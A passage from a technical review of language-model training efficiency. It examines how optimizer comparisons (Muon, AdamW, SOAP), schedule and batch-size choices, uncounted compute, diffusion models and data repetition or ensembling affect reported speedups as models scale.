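| Liu and colleagues | 400M to 1.5B | AdamW: fitted formula. Muon: AdamW's learning rate, after matching the size of the updates | About 2 throughout |
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | 130M to 1.2B | AdamW: full search at one data budget. Muon: fitted formula, one or two learning rates | 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190M to 1.4B | muP and 1/width weight decay for both | About 1.4 throughout |

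Muon's multiplier over AdamW can be the same at every model size and still be too high, if poor tuning wastes the same share of AdamW's compute at each size. Liu and colleagues used AdamW learning rates that were low by the standards of the Wen benchmark. If better learning rates would have made AdamW about 1.4 times faster, their multiplier of 2 would drop to about the 1.4 that Qiu and colleagues measured.

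Liu and colleagues' rule for setting Muon's learning rate is also doubtful as a general rule. When Qiu and colleagues used it and changed only the model's width, the best learning rate shifted. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found the same shift for this version of Muon under standard scaling, and a muP-style rule fixed it. But Liu and colleagues also changed depth, batch size and training length as their models grew, so errors in their rule may have partly cancelled out.

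The Wen benchmark has the opposite weakness. Its AdamW baseline at 1.2 billion parameters is strong, but the team kept Muon's weight decay at the value found on smaller models. Qiu and colleagues' experiments show that bad scaling can cause a decline as large as the benchmark's, but not that it did so there, where the team also retuned the learning rate. Another independent benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, also found that the speedups shrink as models grow.

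In their follow-up, Wen and colleagues link the decline to constant weight decay. They replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again about 10% faster than AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% faster, and its lead grew with training length. The best learning rate also varied less as the models became deeper or wider, by a factor of about 1.4 compared with 2 to 4 for the standard versions. However, Hyperball improved Adam as well, so some of the 20% to 30% gain comes from Hyperball rather than Muon.

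Bad transfer of settings therefore probably accounts for much of Muon's apparent decline up to about 1.4 billion parameters.

### Why small baselines are the easiest to under-tune

Errors in the small-model results can also make a gain seem to shrink. Before fitting their scaling laws, Lourie and colleagues ran random searches over hyperparameters at each model size. With 4 configurations per size they saw no law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 a law was clearly visible but predicted larger models poorly. Its predictions became accurate only with 256.

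Small models needed so many trials because a smaller share of their possible configurations worked well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters, where the models were trained on proportionally more data. Four random trials would find at least one of these good configurations 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. For a 90% chance of finding one, about 28 trials would be needed at 4 million parameters and 7 at 134 million.

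A baseline tuned with only a few trials will probably be far from its best at the smallest model size and closer to it at larger ones. If the new method is well tuned, its reported gain will be overstated at the smallest size and will shrink as the models grow, even if its true advantage is constant.

Under-tuning can also put the new optimizer at a disadvantage. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) fixed a list of candidate settings for each optimizer and calculated how much performance would be lost, on average, by picking one at random. The expected loss was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW, so a paper that barely tuned either optimizer could understate Muon's advantage.

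Lourie and colleagues conclude that large models tolerate imperfect settings well, but they allow a wide margin of 0.1 bits per character. At about four characters per token, that is a loss difference of nearly 0.3 nats per token, five times the gap between AdamW and Muon in Qiu and colleagues' smallest model. Imperfect settings can therefore erase a 1.4-fold speedup while a large model's loss stays well within that margin, so the two papers don't necessarily conflict.

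They also tested their approach on where to put a transformer's normalization layers, a question that took researchers nearly three years to settle. The original design put them after each block's output joins the main signal (post-norm), and later models put them before the block (pre-norm). Lourie and colleagues tried 128 configurations of pre-norm at each of 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. For post-norm, they tried about 512 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. Pre-norm scaled better over this range and was easier to tune, which agrees with today's practice in much larger models.

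All those runs together took less compute than five runs of a billion-parameter model, by the researchers' own figures. However, the researchers knew the accepted answer in advance. Their fits also left some doubt about much larger sizes, where post-norm would eventually do better if the two designs have different irreducible losses.

A baseline can also be poorly tuned at the larger size. The open-source project nanochat keeps a leaderboard for the fastest training of a model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Its 26-layer model had inherited a batch size of about 500,000 tokens from tuning on a 12-layer one. Doubling the batch size helped cut training time by 5%, from 2.91 to 2.76 hours, though about 3 percentage points of that came from training on fewer tokens. A new method tested with a well-chosen batch size would have beaten the old baseline partly because of the batch size. It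 would not have had this advantage at 12 layers, where the baseline's batch size had been tuned, so its gain would have appeared to grow with model size.

Retuning at every size can even reverse a trend. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a version of Muon whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. The models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters (the active ones) for each token. With the same settings for both versions, the new one had a compute multiplier of 1.52 at 1.9 million active parameters. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each version, the multiplier fell to 1.03.

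Xin repeated the comparison at 3.9 million and 15 million active parameters. With shared settings, the gap between the versions shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte of text. When each version was tuned, the gap grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. This growth is uncertain because the two larger sizes were each run with only one random seed, and some of the best settings fell outside the range tested. Even so, a researcher who kept the settings fixed would have reported a much larger gain and concluded that it shrinks with model size, while the tuned runs suggest that it grows.

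Extrapolating the best settings instead of retuning would have increased the loss at the largest size by 0.0014 to 0.0020 bits per byte, a sizeable part of the gap.

This tuning method, which Xin took from Microsoft AI, sweeps the learning rate together with the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. An earlier Microsoft AI report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), notes that the apparent benefits of new methods and datasets often shrink as compute grows. The company tests each proposed change on increasingly large models before adopting it.

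### Muon above 2 billion parameters

Muon has kept an advantage in most tests on larger models, but few of those tests tuned both optimizers. One exception is Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?*, which swept the learning rate for each optimizer and trained models of 4.7 billion parameters. Muon takes longer per step, so Lingle ran it for 43,000 steps and AdamW for 50,000 to equalize the running times. Muon finished with a loss of 2.237 and AdamW with 2.243.

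On the fitted loss curve from the earlier worked example, AdamW would need about 9% more tokens to close that gap. Muon had also seen 14% fewer tokens, so its token multiplier is roughly 1.27 and its running-time multiplier is roughly 1.09. These figures are rough because they come from one pair of best runs and a borrowed curve, with only the learning rate retuned. They suggest that Muon keeps a token advantage at more than three times the size, though somewhat below Qiu and colleagues' 1.4.

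In Wen and colleagues' follow-up, Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's at 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens. On the same curve, AdamW would need about twice as many tokens to catch up. That is much more than the 20% to 30% the same method gained at 1.2 billion parameters. Since the team chose both sets of hyperparameters by hand, a weak baseline could account for part of the difference.

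Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, used a similar modification of Muon in mixture-of-experts models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, 810 million of them active. They tuned each optimizer's learning rate on their smallest model and used a rule to set it for the larger ones. The modified Muon matched AdamW's loss with about half the compute across the whole range. It needed no correction for width, but AdamW and ordinary Muon relied on a transfer rule that the team hadn't verified in this setting, so any error in that rule would have made the baselines look worse.

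Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA ran the largest direct comparison, reported in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They trained one model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each took about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly 200 times as many as Qiu and colleagues' largest model. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both, even though its batches were twice as large as AdamW's on the 72-billion-parameter model.

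Benchmark results were less uniform. In the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon's average was 4.5 points higher than AdamW's on coding and 3.3 points lower on mathematics. The team doesn't give an efficiency multiplier. It set Muon's learning rate by matching the size of AdamW's updates, as Liu and colleagues had, and used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout. It didn't sweep settings for either optimizer, so the size of the gap between them could partly reflect the settings used.

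Their experiments with SOAP show that a small test can miss a serious instability. The standard version updates its estimate of the gradient's structure only every ten steps or so, and each update leaves out the newest gradient. With large batches, a 621-million-parameter model trained this way oscillated early on but recovered, while an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Updating at every step with the current gradient solved the problem. Someone who had tried only the original version at 8 billion parameters could have concluded that SOAP's advantage disappears with scale.

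Evidence from outside language modelling supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared the two optimizers in generative models that learn to produce samples by removing noise, at four sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss at every size after the same number of steps, but each step took longer, which offset some or all of its advantage in running time.

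Moonshot AI trained a much larger model, Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the company used a variant of Muon and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V4 also used Muon. Companies are unlikely to risk runs of this size on an optimizer that did badly in their own tests, so their choice is some evidence of an advantage. But without a comparable AdamW run, we can't tell how much compute Muon saved.

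A lead in pretraining also may not last through later training. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with either Muon or AdamW, then fine-tuned them. The AdamW models did better after fine-tuning once the pretraining data exceeded a certain amount. This reversal came at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters in larger models, so part of Muon's practical advantage could shrink with scale even if its pretraining multiplier holds.

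## Matching compute, training schedule and batch size

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods are carefully tuned. One run may have finished its learning-rate schedule while the other is only partway through, or the new method may use computation that nobody counted.

### Why the end of a run matters

Most pretraining runs raise the learning rate to a peak during warmup and then lower it. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over the rest of the run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it at the peak and lowers it only near the end, often over the last tenth of the steps.

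The loss drops sharply during this decay. The loss is often pictured as a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Large steps move the model quickly along the valley but also bounce it from side to side, which keeps the loss high. As the steps shrink, the model settles towards the floor. A model in the middle of its schedule can therefore have a clearly higher loss than a finished one, even if it has travelled just as far along the valley.

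Suppose a new method takes half as long per step as the baseline, and both run for 10,000 steps on a cosine schedule. When the new method finishes, the baseline is at step 5,000 and its learning rate is still at half its peak. Comparing the two models at that moment favours the new method. A fair test would give the baseline a schedule that ends at step 5,000.

Reading the baseline's loss partway through a run, before the learning rate has decayed, can inflate a token multiplier. If the baseline's curve comes from a single run of 40 billion tokens with a late decay, most of the final drop in loss happens close to 40 billion. A new method that completes its decay at 20 billion could then look nearly twice as fast without being any better. The baseline's curve should instead join the final losses of separate runs, each with its own complete schedule.

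In the optimizer benchmark by Wen and colleagues, the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate fell. Changing the weight decay could also make the loss fall faster at first but level off too early. The team therefore compared only final losses and objected to the unfinished runs in Moonshot AI's report on Muon.

The final learning rate also matters. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov and colleagues found that decaying to the customary 10% of the peak gave a much worse loss than decaying to 1%. The original SOAP experiments used 10%, along with a very low weight decay and an extra term in the loss. When Semenov and colleagues trained a 583-million-parameter model with their own settings, AdamW outperformed SOAP. The shape of the schedule made less difference, generally under 5% of the compute, but that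 is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched optimizers.

Even among complete runs, the ranking of methods can change with training length. Semenov and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with AdamW and found that a weight decay of 0.5 beat 0.1 at every training length except the longest, 16.8 billion tokens. At 720 million parameters, they found that SOAP beat AdamW up to the Chinchilla ratio but fell behind in longer runs. Wen and colleagues instead found that SOAP's lead grew with more data. One possible reason is that Semenov and colleagues mostly tuned near the Chinchilla ratio and kept those settings for longer runs, while Wen and colleagues retuned at each data budget.

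### Six methods with equal machine time

*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key et al., 2023), the best-known test of schedule effects, retested six methods claimed to speed up training and found unfair schedules in the original papers for four of them.

- Layer stacking trains a shallow model first, then copies its layers to double the depth and continues training.
- Layer dropping skips randomly chosen layers, more often as training goes on.
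- Selective backprop computes the loss on a large pool of examples and trains mainly on those with the highest loss.
- RHO loss picks examples on which the model does much worse than a small reference model, to avoid wasting effort on text that is simply unpredictable.
- Lion and Sophia are optimizers.

The team used two older kinds of transformer that learn by filling in hidden text: a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, and T5-Base. Each method got 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Because the same program can run at different speeds on different machines, the team calculated "reference system time" by measuring the time per step on one machine and multiplying it by the number of steps. They tied the learning-rate schedule to this time so that every run, including the baseline, finished its decay exactly when its time ran out. They also tuned each method's hyperparameters.

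After pretraining, they fine-tuned the T5 models to follow written instructions and scored how closely the answers matched reference answers (higher is better):

| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (AdamW) | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

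Layer stacking outperformed the baseline in short runs. After 6 hours it scored higher than the baseline did after 12, so its multiplier in machine time was more than 2. After 24 hours it scored below the baseline, so the multiplier had dropped below 1. A paper that tested only the 6-hour budget could have correctly reported a twofold speedup for a method that gives no benefit in a run four times as long.

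On BERT, no method clearly beat the baseline after 24 hours. Layer stacking averaged 79.4 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against 78.3 for the baseline, but the baseline's score varied by 1.1 points between random seeds. The two methods that select examples, selective backprop and RHO loss, had validation losses of 2.18 and 2.16, worse than the baseline's 2.10.

Selective backprop and RHO loss spend time selecting examples, so they had made fewer updates than the baseline when time ran out. Kaddour and colleagues therefore repeated the 12-hour test without counting selection time. RHO loss then reached a validation loss of 2.19, slightly better than the baseline's 2.21, but scored lower on GLUE. Selective backprop reached 2.23, still worse than the baseline, so selection time was not the only reason it had failed.

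The results for Lion and Sophia are less convincing. On GLUE they scored about 6 points below AdamW, a much larger gap than other tests suggest. Wen and colleagues later found that Lion was at most about 5% slower than AdamW after thorough tuning. The training recipes for BERT and T5 came from earlier work with other optimizers, and both Lion and Sophia were unstable until the team changed the numerical precision or rescaled the updates. The study is strong evidence against the speedups claimed for these methods, but it probably understates how well the two optimizers can perform.

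### Batch size and the order of the optimizers

A larger batch averages the gradient over more text, which makes each update less noisy but allows fewer updates for the same number of tokens. Optimizers differ in how well they handle noise and in how much progress they make per update, so changing the batch size can change which one performs best.

Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models and ranked AdEMAMix first overall. AdEMAMix is AdamW with a second, slower running average of past gradients. Mars was close behind it in the largest models, and both ranked ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above Mars but didn't test AdEMAMix, so the two benchmarks conflict only on the order of Mars and Muon.

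Wen and colleagues offer batch size as the explanation, and the two groups' batch sizes differed because of their hardware. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning on small models with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, on up to eight graphics processors. Wen and colleagues used 128 of Google's chips, which run efficiently only on large batches, and never went below 400,000 tokens. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour optimizers that average noise away, such as AdEMAMix and Mars, while large batches should favour matrix-based optimizers.

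That argument fits AdEMAMix better than Mars. In the runs by Semenov and colleagues, Mars did badly with batches of 16,000 tokens, improved at 131,000, and came second at 262,000. It came second again at 720 million parameters with batches of a million tokens, far ahead of Muon. If small batches were the reason for its high rank, its rank should have fallen as the batches grew.

Other differences may matter more. The original Muon applies no weight decay to the large weight matrices, and Semenov and colleagues got much better results from D-Muon, a version that does. But D-Muon also trailed Mars at 720 million parameters. For models of roughly that size, the Wen team preferred learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008, while the Semenov team used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. The Wen team also tuned a separate learning rate for Muon's embedding layers. Running Mars and D-Muon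 at a million tokens per batch with the higher learning rates would test this explanation.

According to the online edition of *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the paper's results led the Swiss AI Initiative to use AdEMAMix to train its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Apertus models. The use of AdEMAMix for Apertus, like the use of Muon for Kimi K2, doesn't show how large the speedup was.

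Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of batch size in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*. They trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens each. They tuned four optimizers separately at each batch size: Muon, Adam, Adafactor and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). All four reached a similar loss at the smallest batch sizes. As the batches grew, every optimizer performed worse and the gaps between them widened.

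One explanation for why more sophisticated optimizers help more with large batches is that a large batch leaves fewer updates for the same amount of text, so each update has to be larger. The gradient describes the loss only near the current parameters, so a large update needs a better estimate of the loss further away. A more sophisticated optimizer provides that estimate, but small updates hardly need it.

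A token multiplier for Muon is specific to the batch size at which it was measured. Frontier runs spread each batch over thousands of chips and can use many millions of tokens per batch, so a small-batch test may understate how many tokens a matrix-based optimizer such as Muon would save at frontier scale. A large-batch test on a small model may overstate the saving, because AdamW might have done better with a smaller batch. The fairest comparison uses the best batch size for each optimizer, within the range that the hardware can run efficiently.

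Changing the batch size also requires changing other settings. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients and multiplies the old average by a constant, $\beta_2$, at every step. A fixed $\beta_2$ means that the average covers a fixed number of steps, and therefore less text when batches are small. Marek and colleagues keep the amount of text constant. If the batch size changes from $B$ to $B^*$, the new constant is

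$$\beta_2^* = \beta_2^{\,B^*/B}$$

With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 512 sequences per batch, a gradient loses half its weight after about 13.5 steps, or 6,900 sequences. The rule keeps that number of sequences fixed, so for a batch of one sequence it gives $\beta_2 = 0.9999$. An earlier study found that small batches hurt Adam, but it kept $\beta_2$ at 0.95 throughout. When the team repeated that experiment with the new rule, batches of 16 and 32 sequences did as well as batches of 128 and 256.

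Their larger runs also show how much a comparison depends on tuning the baseline. At 1.3 billion parameters, Adam with one sequence per batch beat AdamW with 512, but the AdamW run used the untuned GPT-3 settings. At 124 million parameters, where they tuned the learning rate of every optimizer, the two performed equally well.

### Computation missing from the count

A token multiplier counts only the text that the final model reads. To convert it into a compute multiplier, let $m$ be the token multiplier at a fixed model size. Let $h$ be the extra compute per training step, and $s$ the compute spent outside the run, both as fractions of the new run's ordinary training compute. Then

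$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{m}{1 + h + s}$$

For matrix-based optimizers, $h$ can be small. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good implementations keep it below 10%. Semenov and colleagues found that most optimizers ran at nearly the same speed, except SOAP, which slowed noticeably as models grew. Their batches of only 16 sequences exaggerate the slowdown, because an optimizer does the same work per update regardless of batch size.

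Methods that score training data use extra compute. Scoring a token takes about two operations per parameter, since it needs no gradient. In Kaddour and colleagues' *No Train No Gain*, RHO loss scored ten examples for each one it trained on. This adds 20 operations per parameter to the usual 6 for each trained token, bringing the total to about 4.3 times the ordinary compute. *No Train No Gain* measured 5.3 times the ordinary training time for RHO loss and 1.7 times for selective backprop. The RHO loss figure excludes training the reference model, because many runs could share it.

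Take a method that combines a new optimizer with data selection and reports a token multiplier of 2. It trains a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and the baseline needs 40 billion, or $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A scoring model with 500 million parameters reads three candidate tokens for each one the method keeps. The new method's full bill is:

| Item | Operations |
|---|---|
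| Training on 20 billion tokens | $1.20 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Optimizer overhead of 10% | $0.12 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Scoring 60 billion candidate tokens | $0.60 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Training the scoring model on 10 billion tokens | $0.30 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Total | $2.22 \times 10^{20}$ |

The compute multiplier is 2.4/2.22, or about 1.08. If the scoring model already exists, it rises to 1.25. (Letting the baseline choose its best model size would lower both figures by about 3%.)

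For a larger model, with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, using the same scoring model on 6 trillion candidates adds only about 0.5% to the training compute. If the token multiplier is still 2 and the small scoring model still picks useful text, the compute multiplier is about 1.8. In this case, when all the compute the method uses is counted, the small experiment understates the method's value at scale.

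Paraphrasing training data also adds proportionally more compute for small models than for large ones. Generating a token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations, nearly three times as many as training a 1-billion-parameter model on that token. For a 100-billion-parameter model, generating the token adds less than 3% to the training compute.

Other methods add compute that grows with the model. An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to train as one of its members, whatever their size, and all five must run whenever someone uses the ensemble. Some methods train a model to imitate the predictions of a larger teacher. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters, generating its predictions raises the training compute to 4.3 times the usual amount, not counting the teacher's own training. That multiple stays the same if teacher and student grow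 in proportion.

Two methods that use the same number of operations can take different amounts of time, because chips also spend time moving data and waiting for one another. A compute multiplier based on operation counts is a good guide to training time only if both methods use the hardware about equally well.

### Diffusion models and repeated text

In 2025 two groups reported that masked diffusion language models learn far more from repeated text than standard autoregressive models, which predict each token from those before it. For each training sequence, the program hides a random fraction of the tokens, between 0 and 1, and the masked diffusion model learns to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps.

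Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, cite estimates that diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute to match standard ones in a single pass over fresh text. They trained 100 models of each kind on only 25, 50 or 100 million tokens, for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the best standard model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, then got worse because it was memorizing the text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving.

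The fitted formula predicts that diffusion overtakes autoregressive models at about $5 \times 10^{19}$ operations with 100 million unique tokens. With 10 trillion tokens, it predicts more than $10^{30}$, tens of thousands of times the compute of a frontier run. This extrapolates far beyond the fitted data, but even a large error would keep diffusion behind for a laboratory with that much text, so the claim matters when data is scarce.

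In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same crossover in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well on benchmarks as a standard model trained on 1.5 billion, so they estimated that it was more than three times as data-efficient. They trained both kinds of model with the same hyperparameters, which they considered unfair to diffusion because researchers had spent years tuning those settings for standard models.

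But researchers had tuned these settings mostly for fresh text. Both groups used a weight decay of 0.1, and training for many passes over a small dataset requires much stronger regularization (techniques that discourage memorizing). *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that over 96 passes through 1 billion tokens, removing weight decay badly damaged the standard model but hardly affected the diffusion model. Random masking already changes the diffusion model's task on each pass, so the shared settings gave only the standard model too little regularization.

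Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* with models of 0.6 billion parameters and 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. The standard model averaged 46.8% accuracy on six benchmarks, and the diffusion model averaged 48.1%. Raising the standard model's weight decay to 0.5 increased its average to 50.0%. Dropout in its feed-forward layers, which randomly switches off a tenth of the values during training, increased its average to 51.3%.

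Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried dropout on standard models without success, but only in the attention layers, where the model combines information from different positions. Gao and colleagues also found that attention dropout did little for benchmark scores. Prabhudesai and colleagues had not tested two other remedies that work well.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, gave both kinds of model stronger weight decay. These are their validation losses with 100 million unique tokens:

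| Model and weight decay | 140M | 257M | 664M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Standard, 0.8 to 1.6 | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, 0.8 to 1.6 | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

At 257 million parameters and with the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 0.28 lower than the standard model's. The recipe with stronger weight decay lowered the standard model's loss by 0.46 and put it slightly ahead. That recipe also used a learning rate five times higher, so the improvement can't be attributed to weight decay alone. The standard model needed 16 passes over the data, compared with about 500 for diffusion.

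The standard models' small lead in the last two rows doesn't prove they are better. A diffusion model's computed loss is an upper bound on its true loss. Xu and colleagues also tuned the standard models thoroughly, but gave the diffusion models the same weight decay and didn't tune their other settings. The gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.02 as the models grow, so diffusion models might still do better at larger sizes. Neither follow-up repeated Ni and colleagues' largest experiment, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model overtook a standard one after about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code.

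Random masking seems to help standard models a little, even with strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues had a standard model predict the next token twice for each sequence, once from the full text and once with some of the earlier tokens hidden. The improvement grew from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. Processing every sequence twice roughly doubles the compute per step, so at the same number of steps the method makes sense only for someone who is short of text and has compute to spare.

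## How savings from repeated, paraphrased and ensembled data change with scale

A laboratory that is short of text can train on what it has many times, have another model paraphrase it, or train several models on it and average their predictions. In pretraining from scratch, these methods have produced token multipliers of up to about 13, though the largest come from a corpus of only 100 million tokens. Whether the savings would persist with trillions of tokens depends largely on the value of derived tokens, which are made by repeating or paraphrasing an existing corpus. The evidence conflicts on how that value changes as the corpus grows.

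### Five times less data at 200 million tokens

The 5.17-fold data saving that Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 is an estimate for infinite compute. On 200 million tokens, the standard recipe, with its usual weight decay of 0.1, could not get the loss below 3.75, because larger models and more passes over the data eventually led to overfitting. With weight decay of up to 3.2, the loss kept falling as the models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. Ensembling lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.43 and 5.17 times as much to reach 3.17.

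The models actually trained saved less. The best single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had a token multiplier of 2.09, and an ensemble of five such models had a multiplier of 3.75.

To see whether the saving persists, the team repeated the exercise with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated multiplier stayed at about five. They then fitted a curve to each recipe's four estimates,

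$$L(D) = \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}} + E$$

The exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24 and the floors $E$ between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes share an exponent and floor, the multiplier between them is $(A_1/A_2)^{1/\alpha}$ at every corpus size, which is why the saving is predicted to persist.

Four points are very few for fitting a curve with three constants, and the prediction is sensitive to the floor. The standard recipe has the lowest floor of the three, 1.89. If the ensemble recipe's floor were 1.96, the top of the range, its multiplier would fall to 1 between 4 and 8 trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect equal floors, since any good recipe should approach the entropy of the text with unlimited data and compute. But their data can't confirm that the floors are equal, and they advise readers to treat the estimated limits as rough.

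The estimates for larger corpora also rely on more extrapolation. The team's largest model had seven parameters per token on the 200-million-token corpus but less than one on the 1.6-billion-token corpus, which left it much further from the infinite-model limit on the larger corpus. Keeping seven parameters per token on an 18-trillion-token corpus would require a model with 126 trillion parameters.

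The final model can be smaller than the ensemble. A single 300-million-parameter model trained on text generated by an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The same paper reports a 17.5-fold data saving for continued pretraining, in which a trained model learns from additional text. Eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. One copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But that copy was trained with batches of 512 sequences, while the other eight used batches of 64. The smaller batch size alone raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5% for a model trained on 4 billion tokens, so the comparison probably overstates the saving from repetition and ensembling.

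### Thirteen times less data at 100 million tokens

The Slowrun is a public challenge to reach the lowest loss on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold saving in data. An ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on those 100 million tokens and matched a standard model trained on 1 billion.

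Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the figure to 12.9 that June. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate within each run and saved a model after every two passes over the data, instead of training every member of the ensemble from scratch. After the first few cycles, each model also learned to imitate the one saved before it. They then used a small held-out text to set each saved model's weight in the final average. The largest version made 960 passes across five runs.

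The multiplier comes from a reference curve for the open-source project nanochat, whose best loss was 3.003 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.967 with 1.4 billion. The ensemble's loss of 2.987 matches what nanochat would reach with about 1.29 billion tokens, or 12.9 times the 100 million the ensemble used.

This reference performs poorly on small datasets. With 100 million tokens, nanochat's loss was 4.73. Q Labs' own network reached 3.80 after one ordinary pass over the same amount of text and 3.37 after four. On the reference curve, those losses correspond to multipliers of about 2.3 and 4.0. A better network and four plain passes therefore account for a factor of about 4, and the ensemble and everything else account for the remaining factor of about 3.2. Kim and colleagues' baseline was already trained on repeated data, which helps explain their smaller multipliers.

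Extra passes also help because they give the model more updates, a benefit that has little to do with getting more out of the text. At the half-million-token batch size that Mandal and colleagues used for much of training, one pass over 100 million tokens gives the model only about 200 updates, and a second pass doubles that number.

These experiments used one corpus size and one model size, so they provide no evidence about how the saving changes with scale.

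### A scaling law for derived tokens

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tried to measure that change directly. Their compute-data law extends the usual loss law to a corpus of $D$ fresh tokens plus $D'$ derived ones:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{b}}$$

The effectiveness $\eta$ is the average value of a derived token. It is 1 if derived tokens are as good as fresh ones and 0 if they are useless.

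The team built the law in four steps.

1. They fitted the usual loss law to runs that saw each token once.
2. For each run with derived tokens, they calculated the value of $\eta$ that would make the formula give the observed loss.
3. They found that $\eta$ falls as derived tokens are added, and that the total contribution levels off. With $r = D'/D$, which for repetition is the number of extra passes, they described this as

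$$\eta = \frac{R^*}{r}\left(1 - e^{-r/R^*}\right)$$

4. They let the constant $R^*$ depend on the model and the corpus:

$$R^* = K\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho} N^{\sigma}$$

When $r$ is small, $\eta$ is close to 1. As $r$ grows very large, $\eta r$ approaches the saturation ceiling $R^*$, which is the most fresh-equivalent data that derived tokens can add, as a multiple of the corpus. The original text and the derived tokens together are therefore worth at most $1 + R^*$ times the corpus size in fresh data. An earlier law by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) is the special case in which $R^*$ is the same for every model and corpus.

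The models had 14 million to 600 million parameters, and the fresh corpora had 30 million to 30 billion tokens. For paraphrasing, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote each document up to 16 times, for example as a list of questions and answers or as a table. The team tuned the learning rate and weight decay. These are the fitted constants, with the 95% confidence intervals the paper gives:

| Constant | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
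|---|---|---|
| $\ln K$ | 10.93 (9.7 to 13.5) | 30.50 |
| $\rho$ | −0.42 (−0.71 to −0.15) | −1.52 |
| $\sigma$ | −0.41 (−0.55 to −0.35) | −1.30 (−1.35 to −1.26) |

The one-pass constants are $E = 1.35$, $A = 205$, $B = 16{,}597$, $a = 0.283$ and $b = 0.435$.

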